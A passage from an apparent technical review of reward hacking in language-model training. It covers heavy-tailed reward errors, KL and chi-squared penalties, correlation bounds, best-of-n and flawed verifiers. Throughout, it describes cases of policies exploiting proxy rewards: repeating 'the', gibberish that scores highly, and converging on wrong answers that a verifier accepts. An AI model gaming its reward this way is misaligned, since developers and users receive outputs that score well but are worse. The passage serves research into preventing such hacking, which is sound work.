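Because a policy chooses tokens, the proof of Theorem 3 converts the new score distribution into a policy. It multiplies the probabilities of all responses that score above $t$ by one factor and those of all other responses by another. Responses with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the response distributions equals the KL divergence between the score distributions. The prefix formula then gives a policy that produces this response distribution. Therefore, if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy return with an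 arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

This alone doesn't show that the high scores are errors, since the true reward could be heavy-tailed as well. But if the true reward is light-tailed, it cannot rise much at a small KL divergence (Theorem 2). Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, where the proxy return is huge and the true return is no better than before training. In the power-law case, the proxy return goes from 2 to 4, while the average of a true reward between 0 and 1 changes by at most 0.001. These results don't require the error and the true reward to be independent.

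The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a KL penalty rather than a KL limit, the KL divergence and the proxy return will more likely both grow. Exponential tilting behaves this way. Suppose one useless response has a reference probability of $10^{-9}$ and a proxy score of 1,000, and all the others score between 0 and 1. The useless response's probability is about 2% at $\beta=60$ and about 99% at $\beta=40$. In general, a response with reference probability $p$ gets most of the probability when its lead in score exceeds about $\beta\log(1/p)$. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of rarity, so a response a thousand times rarer needs a lead only $6.9\,\beta$ larger.

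Best-of-n is safer in this respect because it can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely as before. Even with $n=1{,}000$, the useless response has a probability of at most one in a million.

Kwa and colleagues also produced the effect in training. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward, and made a proxy reward by adding a heavy-tailed error based on how often the response contained the word "the". They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, on this proxy using PPO and an adaptive KL penalty with a target of 0.5. The model at first wrote reasonable text with a few extra uses of "the", but later filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

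### Lucky results from random tools

Theorem 3 relies on the policy being able to make any finished text more likely, which it can't always do when the text includes random tool results. Suppose an agent calls a tool on half of its attempts and scores 0 on the rest. The tool returns a random score that exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ for $t \ge 1$. The agent can call the tool more often, but it can't make a high score more likely on any given call. So although its returns are heavy-tailed, no policy can average more than 2, the average from always calling the tool.

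When a noisy grader can give the same text different scores, the relevant tail is that of the distribution of average scores across texts. Theorem 3 accounts for this by using each trajectory's average return.

Choosing the highest-scoring run can still select for luck. If the agent always calls the tool, the best of 100 runs scores about 18 on average, but a fresh run still averages 2. An agent that is allowed to rerun the tool and submit its best result could learn to select lucky results within a single episode.

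Training a model to write fast programs for graphics chips raises both problems, because a measured speed-up has no obvious maximum and timings are noisy. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) caps the speed part of its reward at 1.5, which a program reaches at a fourfold speed-up, partly to make the reward less sensitive to noisy timings and outliers. *CUDA-L1* (2025) smooths sharp jumps in reward so that training doesn't focus too heavily on a single solution, and uses a second model to check whether a program with a sudden large gain is exploiting the reward. That check matters more than the smoothing when the same code reliably produces a falsely fast timing, because the policy can learn to write that code again.

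### What a bounded score rules out

A model with a maximum response length can write only finitely many texts, so their scores have a maximum and no tail is heavy in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

For rewards between 0 and 1, such as those from verifiers and normalised rubrics, Pinsker's inequality gives a firm limit:

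$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde R]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\tilde R]\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

At 0.0059 nats, where the power law allowed a gain of 2, such a reward can gain at most 0.054. Catastrophic Goodhart at a tiny KL divergence is therefore impossible for a verifier. But the limit reaches 1 at 2 nats, and from there it no longer restricts the gain. If a verifier accepts 10% of the reference policy's responses and all the accepted responses are wrong, a policy can reach a proxy return of 1 at a KL divergence of 2.3 nats while every response it gives is wrong.

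Capping a learned reward helps for a similar reason. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, and that lowering the reward cap had a similar effect. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can itself misspecify the goal. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

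### Where independence matters

Kwa and colleagues also have positive results for light tails. They prove in Theorem 4 that if $R$ and $X$ are both light-tailed, $R$ has no upper limit and the proxy has a continuous distribution, then the true return of the KL-penalised optimum grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero.

The printed proof is circular. It bounds the true return from below by a sum that includes half of the true return, then sets that half to infinity, which assumes the theorem's conclusion. The proof also never uses independence between $R$ and $X$, which the paper's discussion lists as an assumption but the theorem's statement omits. The theorem as stated is false without it. For example, if $R$ is standard normal and $X=-2R$, all the stated conditions hold, but the proxy is $-R$ and optimising it drives the true return down without limit.

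Most of the theorem can be repaired by assuming that $R$ and the error $X$ are independent. The tilting factor splits into a product, $e^{\tilde R/\beta}=e^{R/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$, so tilting on the proxy changes the distribution of $R$ exactly as tilting on $R$ alone would. As $\beta$ falls towards 0, the true return then rises towards the maximum of $R$, or without limit if there is no maximum. The tails must also be lighter than every exponential. If $X$ is exponential with a mean of 1, the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ is infinite for $\beta\le1$, and no optimal policy exists.

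Even harmless errors use up some of the KL divergence. If the true return $R$ and the error $X$ are independent standard normals, half of the divergence comes from raising the error. At 8 nats, the true return rises by 2.8, compared with 4 for a perfect proxy.

Theorems 5 and 6 replace the KL penalty with a simpler kind of optimisation that samples from the reference policy and keeps only responses whose proxy score is at least $t$. Both assume that the true reward $R$ and the error $X$ are independent. Theorem 5 also assumes that the error is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and that the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail. Under these assumptions, the average true reward of the kept responses returns to the reference policy's average as $t$ increases. This happens because a very high score almost always comes from an extreme error, and the chance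 of such an error is nearly the same whether $R$ is a little above or below average, so the score provides almost no information about $R$.

Theorem 6 covers errors with a tail so light that $\bar F_X(t+1)/\bar F_X(t)$ goes to zero, when the true reward $R$ has no upper limit. Each extra point of error becomes far less likely than the one before, so very high proxy scores increasingly require a high true reward, and the average true reward grows without limit. An exponential error falls between the two theorems. If its mean is 1 and $R$ is standard normal, the average true reward of the kept responses levels off at 1.

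Kwa and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of best-of-$n$. With independent normal errors, the true reward rose steadily as $n$ increased to 65,536. With heavy-tailed errors (lognormal or Student-t), it usually peaked at an $n$ between about 100 and 1,000 and then declined, even though the errors had only half the standard deviation of the true reward.

When the true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average cannot exceed 1 but can approach it. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that with independent normal reward errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that best-of-n picks a wrong answer shrinks roughly as $e^{-\sqrt{2\log n}/\sigma}$. With $\sigma=1$, going from 100 samples to 10,000 cuts that chance by a factor of only about 3.5.

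*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) drops the assumption that the score distributions of right and wrong answers have the same shape, and compares the highest score in each group. If the distribution for wrong answers has a heavy tail and the one for right answers has a light tail, the highest-scoring answer is almost always wrong once $n$ is large enough.

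An imperfect verifier's error can't be independent of the true reward. The error is 0 or −1 on a correct response and 0 or 1 on a wrong one, so the two distributions can match only if the error is always zero. The same reasoning covers any proxy between 0 and 1 when the true reward takes both of those values. So the positive results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which assume independence, don't apply to imperfect verifiers, however light the error's tails are.

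### Measured tails

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia-based model's scores looked roughly normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. This test is more relevant because the theorem concerns the reference policy's own responses. The scores for these texts were roughly normal, with the longer tail on the low side.

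Random samples rarely contain extreme cases, so the paper also reports a search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.2377, while the Llama model's responses averaged 0.3329. Llama's chance of writing that sequence was only $e^{-1339.7}$, so a policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. The paper gives the gain in reward as 0.02571, but its own subtraction, $0.01\times(2.2377-0.3329)$, comes to 0.0190. Adding the two scores gives the printed figure, so a minus sign may have been dropped. Either gain is small for that much divergence. With the same 13.35 nats, a policy could write only responses from the top 1 in 600,000 or so. By the rule $\beta\log(1/p)$, the sequence would dominate the policy's output only if $\beta$ were below about 0.002. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a stronger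 method might find worse ones.

Later measurements on ordinary responses mostly agree. *BEACON* (2025) found that scores from a Nemotron reward model were roughly normal for most prompts, with occasional outliers on the low side. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a stronger model, on attempts at competition maths problems. The overall distributions were lopsided and often had several peaks, but a normal curve fitted the top 20% of scores in all nine additional cases. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) scored 8,192 responses to each prompt with the reward model it used as the true reward. On the four prompts it examined in detail, the longer tail was again on the low side.

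Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, report tails from light to heavy across 500 prompts, but they use these terms differently. They rescale scores to between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum, which is almost the opposite of a rare, enormous score.

Sampling ordinary responses reveals little about text that the reference policy almost never writes. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched without a KL penalty for text that scored highly on the same 8-billion-parameter Skywork model whose upper tail had looked normal. They found gibberish with an average score of 43.8, compared with 17.5 for answers by GPT-5 and −3.4 for random tokens. If this gibberish is as unlikely per token as Starling's best sequence, about 10 nats, then producing 2,048 tokens of it would require a KL divergence of roughly 20,000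 nats. Its 26-point lead over GPT-5's answers would then outweigh the penalty only if $\beta$ were near 0.001 or lower. The true divergence could be much smaller, because gibberish often repeats itself and language models predict repetition well.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they deliberately made the tail heavy. They raised a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result with GRPO. They treated a stronger reward model's score as the true reward. With a KL penalty, that score rose and then collapsed. With penalties that punish large probability ratios more heavily, including one based on the chi-squared divergence, it rose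 and levelled off. The transformation preserves the order of the small model's scores, so the collapse came entirely from the sizes of the gaps between them.

GRPO's normalisation limits the effect of such outliers. In a group of eight responses, no normalised score can exceed about 2.6, even if the raw score is a billion. But a huge outlier also inflates the standard deviation, so the other seven responses get almost identical normalised scores and the update barely distinguishes between them.

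### Overoptimisation with light tails

These measurements don't explain why earlier experiments at OpenAI found that the true reward eventually falls as a policy optimises a reward model. Light-tailed errors should prevent that fall if they are independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent of it. A policy optimised for high scores may learn features that the reward model overrates and that also make the response worse. As alternatives, they mention that better searches might find heavy tails in open models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors when the open ones did not.

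Even when the error has light tails, optimizing the proxy can fail if the error depends on the true reward. In the earlier example of four responses with proxy scores of 0 to 3, the error was bounded, yet true reward rose and then fell because the top-scoring response was worthless. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true reward. The true reward is standard normal, and the error is normal with a larger spread when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from responses of middling quality. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true reward of these responses tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, the top of the noisy range, but it still doesn't grow without limit.

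A simple correlation isn't enough to explain a rise followed by a fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study a true reward with variance $a$ and an error with variance $b$, jointly normal with covariance $c$. Among responses with a proxy score above a high threshold $m$, the average true reward is about

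$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\;m.$$

The true return falls as $m$ increases only if $c<-a$, which is impossible when the error varies less than the true reward. The sum $a+c$ is the covariance between the proxy and the true reward, and exponential tilting doesn't change covariances in a joint normal distribution. So if the true return falls at all, it falls from the start. For it to rise and then fall, the relationship between the proxy and the true reward must get worse among high-scoring responses.

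Heavy tails can do more harm than Theorem 5 suggests if the largest errors also fall on the worst responses. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case, where the average true reward goes to its minimum instead of back to the reference policy's average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had earlier called the first outcome strong Goodhart, where optimising the measure further is harmful, and the second weak Goodhart, where it is merely useless.

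Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula that needs no assumption about independence. The change in true return at the KL-penalised optimum is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(R,\;\frac{e^{\tilde R/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\tilde R/\beta}\big]}\right).$$

Optimisation therefore helps exactly when the true reward has a positive covariance with the exponential of the proxy, which gives high scores much more weight than an ordinary covariance does. Developers can estimate this covariance from reference samples before training if they can score the samples on the true reward. The estimate is least reliable where errors are most extreme. A million samples would almost certainly miss the useless response in the example, which has a reference probability of $10^{-9}$, so the formula would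 predict a safe result at $\beta=40$, where that response makes up 99% of the output.

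## What correlation with the true reward guarantees

An ordinary correlation between the proxy and the true reward is usually easier to estimate than a covariance with the proxy's exponential. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan base both a definition of reward hacking and a guarantee on this correlation. They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. For finished text, these are the responses the reference policy writes. The two rewards may disagree completely about responses it never writes.

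Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. The proxy is hackable if this is true of at least one policy that maximises proxy return. In a traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was a short average commute. The trained policy parked a car on the on-ramp, which sped up traffic on the highway but left the cars behind the parked car waiting indefinitely.

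### Ties now count

Under the strict definition, a verifier that accepts some wrong answers is unhackable when there is only one prompt and policies are deterministic, because ties in proxy return don't count. Ties do count under the new definition, so a policy that always gives a wrong answer the verifier accepts makes the proxy hackable if the reference policy is ever right.

With many prompts, whether the proxy is hackable depends on the reference policy's accuracy. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer, and also accepts at least one wrong answer on 30% of prompts. The worst policy with a perfect proxy return is wrong on those prompts and right on the rest, so its accuracy is 70%. So the proxy is hackable if the reference policy's accuracy is 80%, but not if it is 60%.

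In other cases the new definition is more lenient. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1, and proxy scores of 0, 0.6 and 1. This proxy is hackable in the strict sense once policies can randomise. It is not hackable under the new definition, because the only policy with the highest proxy return always gives the best answer.

### The lower bound

Let $G$ be the gain in proxy return over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the proxy under that policy. For one prompt, the chi-squared divergence is

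$$\chi^2=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\Big)^2.$$

Theorem 5.1 states that, for any policy that writes nothing the reference policy never writes,

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\Big(G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy.

For the proof, let $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ be the true and proxy rewards, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The difference $\tilde Z-rZ$ has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise its average by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from a rise in the average of $rZ$, and dividing by $r$ gives the bound.

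Suppose the reference policy is right 60% of the time, gives one particular accepted error 10% of the time, and gives rejected errors the other 30%. The correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.80. Conditioning on acceptance produces a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 0.43 from the reference and an accuracy of 86%, and the theorem guarantees at least 76%. Always giving the accepted error earns the same proxy return, but its divergence is 9, so the bound is negative and guarantees no improvement.

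Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy and work out which would be worst for a given policy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under that worst case. This gives a sharper bound:

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;rG-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2}.$$

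In the example, it is exact for both policies, giving 86% and zero. But it guarantees an improvement only for the same policies as the older bound, because both bounds are positive exactly when $G>\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$.

That condition can be stated in terms of angles. The correlation is the cosine of the angle between the proxy and true rewards. Karwowski and colleagues use a similar angle, but here each response is weighted by its reference probability, so gibberish that the model never writes has no effect. The ratio $G/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is the cosine of the angle between the proxy and the change of policy. In the worst case, the angle between the true reward and the change of policy is the sum of these two angles, so the true return is sure to rise only if that sum is below 90 degrees.

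### Agreement about prompts

With several prompts, the correlation is computed across all of them, so it can be high just because both rewards are higher on easy prompts. Suppose 90% of each reward's variance comes from the prompt and is identical in both, while the other 10% comes from the choice of response and is exactly opposite in the two. The correlation is 0.8, yet every policy change that raises the proxy return lowers the true return. The theorem still holds, since its bound is negative for all these changes, but a developer who saw only the correlation would be badly misled.

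The remedy is to subtract from each reward its average for each prompt under the reference policy. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the theorem also applies to the centred rewards. In the example, their correlation is −1. Centring also removes the constant for each prompt that preference comparisons cannot identify.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any $r$ between 0 and 1 there are cases in which some policy improves both returns but the bound is never positive. Their constructions include states where the policy has no real choice, which play the part of prompts with a fixed outcome. Centring raises the correlation to 1 in these constructions, and the difficulty disappears. In fact, if the centred correlation is positive, some policy always has a guaranteed gain. For a small $c>0$, the policy

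$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big(1+c\,\tilde Z(x,y)\big)$$

raises the true return by exactly $rc$ standard deviations. The constant $c$ can grow only until some response's probability reaches zero. For a verifier on one prompt, that happens when all rejected responses disappear, which is the same as conditioning on acceptance.

### Chi-squared divergence on long responses

The KL divergence of a response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Chi-squared divergence instead compounds across tokens. If the tokens are independent, $1+\chi^2$ for the response is the product of $1+\chi^2$ over the tokens.

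Suppose a response has 1,000 independent tokens, each with a chi-squared divergence of 0.01. The KL divergence is about 5 nats, which is unremarkable for a trained model, but the chi-squared divergence is $1.01^{1000}-1$, or about 21,000. At a correlation of 0.9, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the proxy return has risen by more than 63 standard deviations. With a pass-or-fail verifier, a gain that large is possible only if the reference policy passes less than about once in 4,000 attempts. If proxy scores are normally distributed, a KL divergence of 5 nats allows a gain of at most 3.2 standard deviations, so the bound is positive only if the correlation exceeds 0.9997. The sharper bound has the same threshold.

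Conditioning on acceptance gives a chi-squared divergence of $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 10%, the divergence is 9 whether responses have ten tokens or ten thousand, so length alone doesn't make it large. In a long response, however, a slight change at every token, such as a new style, can make it very large.

The method of selection also matters because it affects the chi-squared divergence. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-n has a divergence of $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, or roughly $n/2$. Exponential tilting on normally distributed scores has a divergence of $e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}-1$. The table gives the correlation above which the theorem guarantees an improvement on one prompt with normal proxy scores.

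| $n$ | KL of best-of-n (nats) | Correlation needed for best-of-n | Correlation needed for tilting at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.93 | 0.997 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.989 | 0.99996 |

These are worst-case figures. If the two rewards were jointly normal, tilting would raise the true return whenever their correlation was positive. But a developer who knows only the correlation can't rule out the worst case.

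Developers also cannot measure correlations this precisely, because a sample can miss a rare, useless response that the proxy overrates. If the proxy is otherwise perfect, the measured correlation is then exactly 1, and the bound implies an improvement even for a policy that writes only that response. The true correlation is slightly below 1, and that policy's divergence is so large that this small difference makes the bound negative.

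### Penalties on actions and on occupancy measures

Theorem 5.1 concerns the divergence between occupancy measures, whereas language-model training usually penalises changes in action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues say the two kinds of penalty are equivalent for chatbots, but they can perform very differently elsewhere. In a simulation of insulin dosing, no penalty on action probabilities beat the reference policy, while penalties on occupancy measures improved on it by up to a third.

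This is true if a whole response counts as one action, and the paper's appendix proves it for every f-divergence, a family that includes KL and chi-squared. When each token is an action, the appendix proves it only for KL, and assumes deterministic transitions and exactly one route to each state. It fails for chi-squared in that case. In the 1,000-token example, the token divergences add up to 10, while the divergence for the whole response is 21,000.

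The two KL penalties still agree when agents use tools or hold long conversations, as long as the transcript records everything. The paper suggests otherwise, but each tool result then has the same probability under both policies, so that probability cancels from their ratio. The penalties can differ if the software deletes or summarises part of the context.

Theorem A.5 in the appendix also shows that penalties based on the average divergence between action probabilities over time can't guarantee an improvement in every environment, however they are scaled. In the counterexample, an agent waits in a good state and has a small chance at each step of leaving for a bad one. Doubling that chance hardly changes the action probabilities at any step, but the agent spends much more time in the bad state.

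This counterexample doesn't apply directly to text, which never returns to an earlier state, but a similar one does. Suppose that at each of 1,000 tokens a model has a 0.1% chance of going permanently off topic. Doubling that chance to 0.2% raises the proportion of derailed responses from 63% to 86%, while the chi-squared divergence per token is only about 0.001. A penalty averaged over tokens would therefore barely penalize the change. Summing the divergences over tokens, as the standard KL penalty does, avoids this loophole.

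The correlation should also be computed over whole responses. In the token-level MDP, both rewards are zero at every token but the last, and these shared zeros inflate the correlation. For example, if two rewards are uncorrelated across 1,000-token responses, and each has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, their correlation over individual tokens is 0.96.

### The language-model experiments

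Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. They did not include training on the "true" reward in the comparison because enough optimisation could hack it too. These are the median true rewards over five runs, at the best setting of each penalty.

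| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the difference between their results is small compared with the spread of the KL runs (standard deviation 0.27). The stronger argument for chi-squared is that it was more reliable. When GPT-4o mini compared the trained models with the reference policy, every chi-squared run won 52% to 54% of comparisons, but one KL run won only 12%. Models trained with chi-squared also beat the reference policy over a hundredfold range of penalty strengths, compared with about a threefold range for KL. The wider range is useful because, as Liu and colleagues point out, developers who cannot see the true reward cannot use it to choose the strength.

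But the KL penalty in this test may not have been the usual one. The experiment added each penalty directly to PPO's loss, as a function of the ratio $\rho=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on sampled responses. The function was $\log\rho+1/\rho-1$ for KL and $\rho+1/\rho-2$ for chi-squared. Averaged over the policy's samples, each equals the intended divergence. But a term in the loss normally affects training only through the probabilities of samples already drawn, so its average gradient differs from the gradient of that divergence. The KL version then gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, with the two policies swapped. That divergence penalizes a policy for abandoning the reference policy's responses, but hardly penalizes it for moving a little probability to bizarre text. The chi-squared version gives the same gradient plus half that of the chi-squared divergence. If the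 code worked this way, the experiment shows that adding a chi-squared term helps, but is weaker evidence about the ordinary KL penalty.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with reward models of the same two sizes. Their policy had a better worst-case return than policies trained with the earlier method or with an ensemble of reward models, though they had trained it for worst-case return. They had to choose a value of $r$ in advance, settled on 0.4 after trying several, and acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it yet. A correlation also places no limit on how bad the true reward can be on responses that the reference policy never writes, so their worst case is undefined there. They estimate the ratio between the two policies with a separate network, and found that the earlier method had trained this network too little, so its policies still produced such responses.

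### Low training error and high regret

Developers normally judge a learned reward model by its error on held-out data. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that low error implies high correlation. If the mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, then $r\ge 1-\epsilon$. Guarantees from low error therefore have the same weakness as guarantees from high correlation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the problem as a shift in distribution, since optimisation can concentrate the policy on the responses that the reward model overrates.

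Suppose half of a model's answers are worth 0.2 and nearly half are worth 0.8, and the reward model scores all of these correctly. The other 0.3% are worth 0.63 but score 0.81. The root-mean-square error is below 0.01, and the correlation between score and true reward is above 0.998. Best-of-4 has a true return of 0.76. Best-of-1,000 picks an overrated answer 95% of the time, and its true return is 0.64. That is still above the reference policy's 0.50, so it isn't hacking by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. But it has a regret of 0.16, which is its shortfall from a policy that always gives an answer worth 0.8.

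*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that this can happen at any scale. It constructs a case where the regret of best-of-n is at least a constant times $\sqrt{n}$ times the typical error. This is possible because a response with probability around $1/n$ can have an error $\sqrt{n}$ times the typical error without changing the average much. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper bound that grows with the largest error on any response, which developers can't determine from an average.

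Accuracy on pairs of responses is even less informative. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that for almost any two levels of accuracy, training on a reward model with the first can raise the true reward much more slowly than training on one with the second. The slower model gives nearly equal scores to the initial policy's responses. Correlation doesn't measure this either, because rescaling the scores doesn't change it.

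### Chi-squared preference optimisation

For a choice among whole responses, the relevant error is the one on responses the new policy writes. By Cauchy–Schwarz again, its average size is at most the typical error under the reference policy multiplied by $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) build a training method on a similar result in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. The method changes one line of DPO, replacing $\log\rho$ with $\rho+\log\rho$, which corresponds to penalising chi-squared and KL divergence together.

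The change limits how much more likely any one response can become. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.05$, the KL-penalised optimum can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. The combined penalty lowers this limit to about 20, up to a constant factor.

They illustrate the difference with a small example in which the reward model learns from 1,000 comparisons. Half the time, the reference policy gives a safe response worth 0.5. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each appear once in 2,000 samples, and all other responses are worth 0. The data may well contain neither rare response, and the reward model may then rank them in the wrong order. If it does, the KL-penalised policy at $\beta=0.05$ gives the bad rare response 96% of the time, compared with 0.5% under the combined penalty. A stronger KL penalty helps, but it also makes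 the policy give the other worthless responses more often. Even at the best setting, the KL-penalised policy scores about 0.03 less than always giving the safe response would, ten times the shortfall of the combined penalty at $\beta=0.05$.

Their main theorem compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi^*$. With $n$ comparisons and a well-chosen $\beta$, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it states that

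$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}}{n}},\qquad C^{\pi^*}=1+\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

$R_{\max}$ is the range of true rewards and $V$ limits the rewards that the policies can imply. The only coverage in the guarantee is the comparison policy's, $C^{\pi^*}$, so the reference policy doesn't have to cover every policy that training might reach, which the corresponding guarantees for DPO require. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to $C^{\pi^*}$. To match a policy that writes only the reference policy's best 10% of responses, developers need about ten times as many comparisons as they would with perfect coverage. To match the policy that drifts by 0.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, they need about 21,000 times as many.

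The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ makes the bound numerically useless when rewards have a wide range. At a range of 10, the factor is again nearly 500 million. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which they assume along with a set of policies that contains the ideal one. Under those assumptions, every error in the reward comes from having too little data and shrinks as more arrives. But if the people who compare responses consistently prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, more comparisons only train the model to match that preference more precisely. The correlation bounds do allow for permanent errors of this kind, but a developer needs to know $r$ to use them and can't learn it from the preference data.

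## How training behaves when the verifier accepts wrong answers

Exact tilting on a single prompt leaves the share of errors among accepted responses unchanged. But Moya and colleagues show that gradient training can raise that share and lower accuracy, even when the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

### Three groups of responses

If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, every response is correct, wrong but accepted, or wrong and rejected. Let $p_C$, $p_E$ and $p_N$ be the probabilities of these three groups, averaged over prompts. The proxy return is the acceptance rate $p=p_C+p_E$, the true return is $p_C$, and the error share $q=p_E/p$ is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. Moya and colleagues model training as gradient ascent on $p$ with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise, which is called gradient flow.

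Since $p_C=p(1-q)$, correctness changes at the rate

$$\dot p_C=(1-q)\,\dot p-p\,\dot q,$$

where a dot means the rate of change over training. Acceptance never falls under gradient flow, so reward rises while correctness falls exactly when $p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$. If this holds even for a moment, the run passes through two policies that make the verifier hackable in the strict sense. A growing error share is not enough, because acceptance may grow fast enough to compensate.

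### One logit per group

In the simplest case there is one prompt, and each group has a single adjustable logit. The error share then follows

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_E}{p_C}=(1-p)(p_E-p_C),$$

so it grows exactly when accepted errors outnumber correct answers. The verifier pays both groups equally, but gradient ascent raises each logit in proportion to the group's own probability, so the more common group gains more.

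Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.2 for correct answers, 0.4 for accepted errors and 0.4 for rejected answers. The probability of a correct answer rises at first, because both accepted groups gain probability from the rejected one, but 79% of this initial gain goes to errors. If $\theta_C$ and $\theta_E$ are the logits for correct answers and accepted errors, then $e^{-\theta_C}-e^{-\theta_E}$ and the sum of all three logits stay constant during training, which is enough to work out the rest of the path.

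| Acceptance | Correct, gradient flow | Error share, gradient flow | Correct, exact tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 67% | 20% |
| 80% | 23% | 72% | 27% |
| 93% | 20% | 79% | 31% |
| 99% | 11% | 89% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 4% | 96% | 33% |

Under gradient flow, correctness peaks at about 80% acceptance and then falls towards zero. Under exact tilting, the error share stays at 67%, so correctness keeps rising towards one third. The two cases have the same verifier, starting policy and final acceptance rate, and differ only in the path the policy takes. If the first two probabilities were swapped, gradient flow would do better than tilting, with correctness approaching 100%.

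Rad and colleagues prove a similar result for several kinds of correct answer, where the kind that starts out most common ends up with all the probability. An accepted error earns the same reward as a correct answer, so it can also end up with all the probability. When each response has its own logit, the outcome depends on how concentrated the probability is within each group. Suppose ten correct responses have a probability of 3% each and one accepted error has 10%. The correct responses together start with three times the error's probability, yet the error's share of the probability on accepted responses grows from 25% towards 100%.

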